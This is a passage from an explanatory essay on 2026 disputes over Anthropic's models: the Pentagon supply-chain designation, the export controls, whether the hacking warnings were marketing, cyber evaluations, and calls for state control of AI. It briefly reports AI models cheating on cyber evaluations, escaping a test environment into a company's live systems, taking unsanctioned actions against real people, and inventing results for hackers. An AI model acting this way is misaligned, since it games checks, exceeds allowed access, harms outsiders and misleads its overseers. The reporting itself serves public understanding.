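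The appeals court took a different view, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. The department reaffirmed its decision in early June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, then upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting.

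Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the 2018 act as requiring no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. The department had also skipped the advance notice the act normally requires, citing urgency. Katsas held that any error was harmless because Anthropic received the department's evidence on 19 March, replied to it and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

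Henderson read the same definition more narrowly. Because it lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", she took it to cover deceptive, subversive acts, not an open refusal to change a contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, takes the other side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that commanders face real uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

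The statutes differ, so both courts could be right about the law, though they disagree about why Hegseth acted. Katsas held that Hegseth excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. The ultimatum of 24 February supports this reading, since it concerned only that term. But Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk. The refusal explains the timing well enough, but Lin's account better fits the ban's reach, which extended to contractors' dealings with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

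The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

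### A preview for the government

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defence against hacking. Trump told agencies to prioritise protecting their own networks, and he gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

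In Section 3, Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the military's signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Only cyber capability counts, so being able to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model.

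Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, and then choose with officials which "trusted partners" would get the model early. The 30 days run up to the model's release to those partners, though news summaries can give the impression that they run up to its public release. The public would get the model after the partners, and Trump set no limit on how long the partners would have it first.

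Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or government approval of new models. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, had fought for this because he thought licensing would let the biggest labs capture their regulator, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay from early August, adds that Sacks's opposition delayed the order a little and shortened the government's review.

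The order bypassed no law, since presidents routinely tell agencies how to use the powers they have, and developers can decline to take part. But it is more secretive than ordinary regulation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which publicly sets out the EU AI Office's powers to demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models. A government has some reason to keep a hacking test secret, because the tasks could show attackers which weaknesses worry it. That reason is weaker for the threshold, and weaker still for how officials choose partners.

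### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class for general use, on 9 June. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered all foreign destinations and all foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have found a way past Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps for a few weeks.

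Anthropic called the action a misunderstanding. It said it had examined a demonstration of the method and found only minor weaknesses, similar to those in other public systems. It could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off every user of both models worldwide.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter. Export control normally works through published rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists the goods, software and technology it controls, and exporters check the list. An "is informed" letter goes confidentially to one company and tells it that a particular transaction now requires a licence. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) go through its legal basis, which depends on three claims:

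1. Export law covers the models. Lutnick cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), under which Commerce can place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces). A Biden-era rule would have controlled some weights, but Trump's Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025.
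2. Foreign use poses the right kind of danger. Lutnick also cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, under which Commerce can require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave this worry some factual basis. But the provision concerns particular countries, and the letter covered foreigners from everywhere.
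3. Letting someone use a model exports it.

Lawyers have the most trouble with the third claim. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The question is whether answering a prompt releases anything, since Fable users receive only answers from the company's servers and never see the weights, design or code. Commerce explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely having potential access to technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on, it took the view that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it.

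The government could reply that access to a model can amount to possessing it. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this to Claude. *Harvard Law Review* compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. *Harvard Law Review* argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make chatting with a model one. The comparison is persuasive as long as distillation is also slow and imperfect, and it would weaken if copying a model this way became cheap.

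Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a single answer might instead count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. That would avoid the problem, because the company clearly does release its models' answers. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or items.

The letter imposed a confidential order on one company instead of a published rule on all. Export regulations permit such letters, but they may not permit this one, which Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called an unprecedented use of the law. The letter also fit poorly with the order Trump had signed ten days earlier, because Anthropic now needed government permission to offer a model to most of the world. It did not strictly contradict Trump's order, since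 section 3(c) says only that section 3 creates no licensing power, and Lutnick relied on other statutes.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the letter struck down. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the model's answers are informational material, which Congress has protected from some trade controls. Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version meant for the public.

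On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The government thus ended the emergency with a lasting commitment from one company, which it obtained by negotiation, without a statute or a published rule. The withdrawal also removed the requirement that Legion was challenging, so its lawsuit may never settle whether answering a prompt is an export.

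### Vetted customers and an unpublished framework

OpenAI was preparing to launch its GPT-5.6 models while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, and it showed the government their capabilities before the launch. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks, while it worked with the administration on the framework Trump had ordered.

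The request did not bypass any rules, because none applied yet. Officials were less than halfway through the 60 days they had to design the voluntary framework, and OpenAI was already following its outline. Without rules, customers outside the chosen group also had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Leicht reports that the administration also stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing. He gives no date, and it is unclear which expansion he means, since Anthropic had announced wider access to Mythos on the day Trump signed his order.

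The deadline for the framework fell on 1 August. Leicht wrote in his essay that the administration had refused, the day before, to publish it. He describes the result as secret guidance on who gets access to the best AI systems. This is only Leicht's account, and he doesn't want intelligence agencies to control AI policy, but the order makes it plausible because it requires a classified threshold and nothing in section 3 obliges officials to publish the rest. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework keeps the 30-day limit, how officials choose partners, or what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

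Congress could set such terms in public. Leicht urged it to pass the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that provides for outside evaluators to test AI systems. He wanted a law soon, even an imperfect one, because he expected the executive branch to keep making the rules by itself otherwise.

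## Are the warnings accurate, or marketing?

Officials imposed the June export controls because they feared what hackers could do with Anthropic's newest models. Much of the public first heard about their hacking abilities from Anthropic, which also sells the models. Critics called the warnings advertising, though several of the critics sell competing products.

### The case for speaking up

By long-standing convention, a security researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details 90 days later, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that is sooner. The delay gives people time to update before attackers learn where to look. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview finds, and its reasons for restricting the model are similar, since the first people to have such a model would know about thousands of flaws before anyone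 else.

In a 22 May update on Project Glasswing, the company added that no developer, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. It warned that if somebody released one anyway, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply.

On this account, saying nothing would have been worse. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale without comment, criminals would have got it on the same day as the banks and software makers they attack. If it had withheld the model without telling anyone, those defenders would have gone on preparing for weaker attacks until a less careful developer caught up. A company that knows something other people need to protect themselves ought to tell them, even if doing so also makes its product look good.

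The argument holds only if Mythos is much better at finding and exploiting flaws than the models already on sale, and if comparable models are coming soon. If older models could do the same work, withholding Mythos would not protect anyone.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 eighteen days after writing that no company had adequate safeguards, which is awkward for its case. It had promised a general release of Mythos-class models "in the near future", once it had far stronger protections, so the launch did not break its word. But the public had little way to judge whether the protections had improved that much in that time.

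### The case that it is marketing

In April Sam Altman, whose company sells competing models, called this kind of warning "fear-based marketing". In DRJ's *Decoding Anthropic’s Era of Fear Marketing*, Craig Jones, chief security officer at the security firm Ontinue, explains how such marketing might work. Anthropic often publishes a new model's safety documents before its price or benchmark scores. A corporate buyer who reads that Anthropic tested the model for its ability to help attack critical infrastructure may conclude that the model is very capable. Jones thinks the documents also reassure compliance departments and attract journalists and policymakers. He criticizes Anthropic for selecting real risks and framing them in ways that suit its business, and for measuring its models against a danger scale it wrote itself, but he does not accuse it of lying.

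Jones adds that Anthropic warns about the wrong attackers. He thinks Claude mostly helps low-skilled criminals work faster, while hackers backed by China or Russia run their own models and don't care what Anthropic restricts. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit his claim about low-skilled criminals quite well. His claim about state-backed hackers is hard to reconcile with the 2025 espionage campaign, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude.

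In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) suggest that the motive is financial. Leading labs have debts relative to income that few other industries would tolerate, and any of them can lose its lead to a rival within months. They need investors' attention, so they publicise small improvements and mix in announcements that "might be categorised as 'Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt'", an old computer-industry term for spreading alarm to influence buyers. Woodward and Rogoyski do not test anyone's motives, however, and they treat the hacking danger as real. Most of their paper advises governments on how to keep access to frontier models for their own defence.

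David Sacks, who had kept licensing out of Trump's June order, made a different accusation, which Axios reports as "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large labs can afford lawyers and testing teams, can withstand long waits for approval, and know the officials who write the rules. A licensing system might therefore protect them from smaller competitors, so they may benefit if their warnings lead to one.

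There is limited evidence that AI labs warn officials about their models to win rules that burden smaller competitors. Amodei's proposals would exempt smaller companies, which would be an odd request if he wanted to burden them. When the administration did impose a licence, it applied only to Anthropic. This is good evidence that warning officials was a poor way to win favourable rules in 2026, but Anthropic could still have wanted them.

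Corporate language may also shape policy without anyone planning it. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) closely examines how wording establishes authority in 75 safety documents from three chatbot companies. The companies described risk as broad and urgent, and they called for regulation selectively. They spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments but left unclear who would answer for a failure. The paper argues that where binding rules are absent, corporate accounts of safety often become the working framework for policymakers. That claim comes from earlier scholarship, though, and a study of company documents cannot show what officials did with them.

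### Truth, sincerity and profit

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof will fail this winter. She might wonder whether it will, whether he believes it, and how much he would earn from the repair. A surveyor can answer the first question, and she can work out the last from his quote. His belief is the hardest to establish and has the least bearing on whether the roof will fail, since he could be honest but mistaken, or lying but right by luck. His interest in the job is a good reason to call the surveyor, but she can't infer from it what the surveyor will find.

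Arguments about AI warnings often confuse a company's motives with the accuracy of its claims. Some critics treat Anthropic's profits as proof that its claims are false, while some defenders treat its evident seriousness as proof that they are true.

The best public evidence of sincerity is that Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model for about two months. Some of its founders had also helped to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, before OpenAI was selling access to its models. This makes a purely cynical reading unlikely. Jones's argument could still hold, because sincere people can give most attention to the worries that help their business. Internal emails about which warnings to publish would be better evidence than either fact.

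### What the testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Mythos Preview soon after the April announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a small target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

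The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The test network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no human defenders or common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

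About a month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling to the public, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score Mythos had achieved in April.

AISI also estimates the longest hacking task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend. The estimate is rough, because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and relies on experts' guesses of how long most of its tasks take a human. Mythos completed all six on every attempt, so the test could no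 longer measure its limits. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may owe more to shortcuts than to hacking skill.

GPT-5.5's results support Anthropic's prediction that others would catch up soon, and weaken the idea that Mythos was uniquely capable. The gap looks larger for the skill Anthropic stressed most, finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks. *ExploitBench*, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests the second part of that skill on 41 recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a specialist in testing companies' defences, Mythos took complete control using 16 to 18 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 using one or two. In a test by the security company XBOW, Mythos was also well ahead at spotting flaws by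 reading a website's source code. GPT-5.5 cost much less to run, and XBOW thought it was probably the better choice for most work.

The same skills soon began to spread. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, so that anyone could download and run it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it within a week. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 did not take complete control with any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so with an average of twenty. But it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Mythos had been the first model to finish that test, three months earlier.

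### What people found in real software

Benchmarks test a model on prepared problems. Anthropic's boldest claim was about real software, and the people who maintain that software can check it.

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on more than twenty billion phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a report he received in May, after someone with access to Mythos ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity, and judged the rest to be an ordinary bug and three false alarms. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", but he also wrote that AI tools in general are significantly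 better at finding security flaws than any earlier kind of code analyser.

The single flaw found in May is fair evidence against the strongest claims for Mythos, though it comes from one scan of one program. Curl may have fewer bugs than most software because experts and automated tools have searched it for years, and Stenberg acknowledges that each new tool finds fewer bugs because earlier ones found the easy ones. But curl still had flaws to find. By the end of June, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the project had recently disclosed 18 vulnerabilities, six of them found by the security company AISLE.

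Mozilla had the opposite experience with Firefox. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A browser is far more complicated than curl and gives attackers many more ways in, which probably explains some of the difference between the two projects' results.

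Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos and had outside firms check some of the results. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later reviewed the company's public ledger of reported flaws. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* described a second batch of reports, this time from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects.

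| Who checked | What they checked | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Six security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases (May) | 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical | 90.6% were real; 62.4% were high or critical |
| curl's security team (May) | 5 vulnerabilities that Mythos called confirmed | 1 was real, with low severity |
| curl's security team (November) | 45 vulnerabilities from Anthropic's service, which may use another model | 5 were real; 36 were ordinary bugs |
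| Software maintainers (about five months into Glasswing) | Findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated | Claude called 91.5% high or critical; maintainers called 51.3% so |

Fairly consistently, most of the defects the models report are real, but their severity ratings are often too high. If the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, Anthropic's scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software by May, even after correcting for these errors. That would support the company's claim to have found thousands.

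Garrity doubts Anthropic's high rate of real findings because the ledger lists more withdrawn reports (245) than fixed ones (202). But fixing takes time, so comparing those two numbers isn't a good way to measure accuracy. It is better to compare the withdrawn reports with all 2,736 findings in the ledger. They make up about 9 percent, which is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic's rate were right. That share could still rise, since maintainers have not finished with most of the reports.

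His figures raise a harder problem for the case for a head start. Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings by then and passed about a tenth of them to maintainers. In May it admitted that people were the bottleneck and that some overloaded maintainers had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold them, because publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers, but outsiders therefore have to wait months to check the totals.

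AISLE tried to show that Mythos wasn't needed. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the piece of code containing one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight spotted it. One also fully explained the subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Fort concluded that the expertise built into a security system matters more than the model inside it.

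Fort's test gave the models only the relevant code, so they did not have to search for it. After an outsider challenged him, Fort found that most of the models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's code after its developers had fixed it. Semgrep, another security company, gave publicly available models the right files and simply asked them to find vulnerabilities, and none identified either flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes both experiments and concludes that Fort's did little to discredit Mythos. Fort says he did not test whether small models could find and exploit a flaw from start to finish.

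If Fort is right, though, the public has more to worry about, because criminals could build a comparable system from cheap models that anyone can download. Withholding Mythos would then protect people less than Anthropic hoped.

### What attackers did

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported case of a large-scale, largely autonomous attack outside a laboratory.

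Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. The model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the hackers had to check its work. Independent analysts noted that the tools were ordinary and that what was new was their coordination and volume. The main account comes from Anthropic, which had the best view of what its model did but also an interest in how the story sounded. Still, a company that only wanted to look impressive would be unlikely to announce that foreign spies had tricked its product.

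Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend themselves, is the best source on the wider picture. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that officials had seen software makers fix far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate.

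Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so fairly easy to detect.

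So Anthropic was right that hacking would soon get cheaper and easier, but these attackers did not need its most alarming capability, the use of unknown flaws, because so many organisations had left known ones open. Perhaps Glasswing's repairs and the restrictions on Mythos also prevented some worse attacks, though that would be hard to detect. The NCSC has since used stronger language. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which it published in December, tells all organisations to recalculate their risk.

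The April announcement said little about what a model might do on its own, and may have understated that risk. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Many journalists wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that the models did what their instructions asked, and that people had switched off safeguards and failed to seal the test environment. AISI also had an accident during a routine evaluation, when AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain.

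### Who made money

Anthropic had something to sell. About three weeks after announcing Glasswing, it launched Claude Security, which scans business customers' code and suggests fixes. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* presents the urgent warning and the security products on the same page. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glasswing's free credits, valued at Anthropic's own prices, were both a gift to defenders and a way to acquire customers.

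Higher revenue after April would not prove that fear caused the increase. Anthropic told buyers in the same announcement that Mythos was dangerous and that it was better than almost any human at a job they needed done, and a model that good would have won customers without the warning.

The company also lost business in 2026, but only some of the loss resulted from its warnings. It lost its defence work over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that loss isn't evidence about the hacking warnings. The June shutdown is more closely connected, because officials acted on fears about the same capabilities that Anthropic had publicised. For eighteen days nobody outside Anthropic could buy Fable 5, and businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Some of the damage may last, as Woodward and Rogoyski now advise countries that depend on American labs to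 hedge with open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off.

OpenAI's tiered access weakens Altman's criticism, since his company seems to accept that some users should not have these abilities. It also shows that a lab can restrict access without dramatic warnings.

Several critics have a stake too. AISLE sells a competing system and followed Fort's article with a promotional piece titled *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's research when he called Mythos "marketing hype", advises the company. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data about vulnerabilities. Stenberg, who maintains a free program, has less to gain. He has kept asking for more scans, including from Mythos, because the reports help him fix bugs. By November he was less patient because most of the 45 flaws Anthropic's service had sent him were trivial, and he thought it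 reasonable to reconsider taking part if that continued.

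## The argument that the state must control anything as dangerous as a weapon

Some critics take the labs' warnings at face value and turn them against the labs. Ben Thompson, who writes a technology newsletter, did this on 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson argues that a company building something as powerful as a nuclear weapon cannot expect to tell the military how to use it. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, rejects the argument but calls Thompson's version the most influential. It runs roughly as follows:

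1. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, and nobody has argued harder that it is heading for that kind of power.
2. Laws ultimately depend on force. International law binds only the countries that a stronger one can punish.
3. Nuclear weapons protect their owners from punishment. The United States can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea.
4. A company that builds AI of comparable power, and keeps the final say over its use, is therefore building a base that could rival the US military.
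5. No state will tolerate that.

Thompson concludes that there are only two options. Anthropic can accept a subordinate position and let Congress and the president decide how its models are used, or the government can destroy the company or remove Amodei. He grants that current models are far from rivalling an army, so his argument is about where the technology is going.

The first premise has stronger support now than it had in March, when it rested on Amodei's remark at Davos about selling chips to China. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, applies the comparison to AI itself, which he thinks will shape all future geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so."

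### Other routes to the same conclusion

The economist Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, argues in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that a state needs a monopoly on force, because it cannot make laws or protect anyone unless it can defeat any private militia. That is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. Smith then imagines that Anthropic builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and keeps it obedient. Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth", whether or not he wanted to be. If several companies succeeded, their chiefs would be warlords and governments would answer to them. Smith does not expect any state, democratic or otherwise, to let this happen.

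Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, makes a democratic argument for state control. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes him as saying that people who want defence companies to go beyond the law want a "corporatocracy". Luckey would defer to the government on these questions whoever is in the White House. He thinks innocent-sounding contract terms conceal policy decisions. If a supplier allows autonomous weapons only for defence, for example, somebody must decide whether a carrier group off a hostile coast is defending anything, and he wants elected leaders to do it. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reports his practical worry that officers would have to check each operation against five companies' different rules.

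Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, imagines that in 1945 a private firm, the McBombalds Corporation, has built the atomic bomb. It offers President Truman bombs that disarm themselves over cities, but keeps its own arsenal, which it can use without that restriction. Torenberg doesn't think it's obvious what Truman should do, but he thinks anyone who objects to the government having such a weapon must explain why somebody else deserves it more. He works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

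The argument also appeals to people with no sympathy for the Trump administration. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) makes a left-wing case for nationalizing the AI companies, on the grounds that oligarchs have got hold of a weapon of mass destruction.

*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, explains how the labs got into this position. They had spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and the comparison cast a few responsible companies as stewards of the technology. The government, the audience in securitization theory's terms, accepted that AI was dangerous but rejected the companies as stewards and chose its own protector. The paper also describes the comparison as partly an attempt at regulatory capture. It offers no evidence of that intent, but its main argument doesn't depend on it.

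### Acting on a future danger

Thompson and Smith both base their arguments on models that did not exist when they wrote. The best argument for acting early is that a company with a superintelligence could refuse to hand it over, so a state that waits may lose its chance to take control. Some of the danger already exists. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that by withholding Mythos, Anthropic treated some abilities as too consequential for an ordinary product launch and so conceded the main premise for state control. The article also cites reports from June that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

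That premise supports much less than Thompson's conclusion. A government that fears a factory will one day make nerve gas can inspect it now and reserve the power to close it, without owning the factory or dictating its contracts. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will also act in stages. Officials would first demand tests and reports, then require permission for certain releases, then draw the labs into classified work. They would consider seizing a company only if those steps failed or a crisis struck.

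Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted most of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within twenty years. He nevertheless thinks democratic governments are meant to be reactive, responding to what the public wants. But some disasters leave nobody in a position to react. Amodei wants binding rules now for the dangers already visible, along with the groundwork for adding stricter ones quickly. That seems the better answer, since it gives the state time without assuming that the most extreme forecast is correct.

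The forecast also has little to do with the two limits in Anthropic's contract. Whether an army may use today's Claude to sift through Americans' location data is a question about surveillance, and the answer doesn't depend on whether AI keeps improving.

### Prediction and justification

Thompson argues that international law is fake because nobody can enforce it, and he applies the same reasoning to a company inside the United States. Wiblin objects that Thompson moves from describing how powerful people behave to telling everyone else to accept it. A harmful or unlawful act is just as objectionable when it is predictable.

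Thompson answered critics in an interview that became The a16z Show's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Limits of Private Power* (2026). He said he had not meant to judge whether events were good or bad and regretted leaving that out. By "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to those with power, and he thought the supply chain designation was probably too broad. This answers much of the objection, but his article also includes his own preferences, such as that the US government hold such power rather than Amodei. That preference needs a defence like Luckey's, because an argument about who has the guns cannot justify it.

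The prediction has a mixed record so far. The government did try to hurt Anthropic, as Thompson expected, but the courts let only one of its two designations stand. By autumn Anthropic had lost its defence work and promised officials some cooperation, but it had kept its two limits and was still selling to the public. It had neither submitted nor been broken, although Thompson offered only those options and Smith writes in Noahpinion that "there is simply no third option." Thompson and Smith could reply that the real test will come when a model rivals an army, but then their argument gives little guidance about what to do before that.

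### Congress or the president

Luckey refers to "legislators and elected leaders" as if they always agreed. The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", which leaves the decision to the executive branch where Congress has passed no law.

On the economics podcast EconTalk (2026), Ball gave the example of weather apps, which collect and sell the locations of people's phones. Officials can buy this information, and in many areas of national security law, buying it does not count as surveillance. Until recently they could study only a few people this way, because analysts' time was scarce. An AI system could do it for everyone without breaking any law. Thompson is as worried about this as Ball is, and wants Congress to pass a law on it. When people tell him that Congress cannot do that, he answers that they are giving up on democracy and letting an unelected executive decide.

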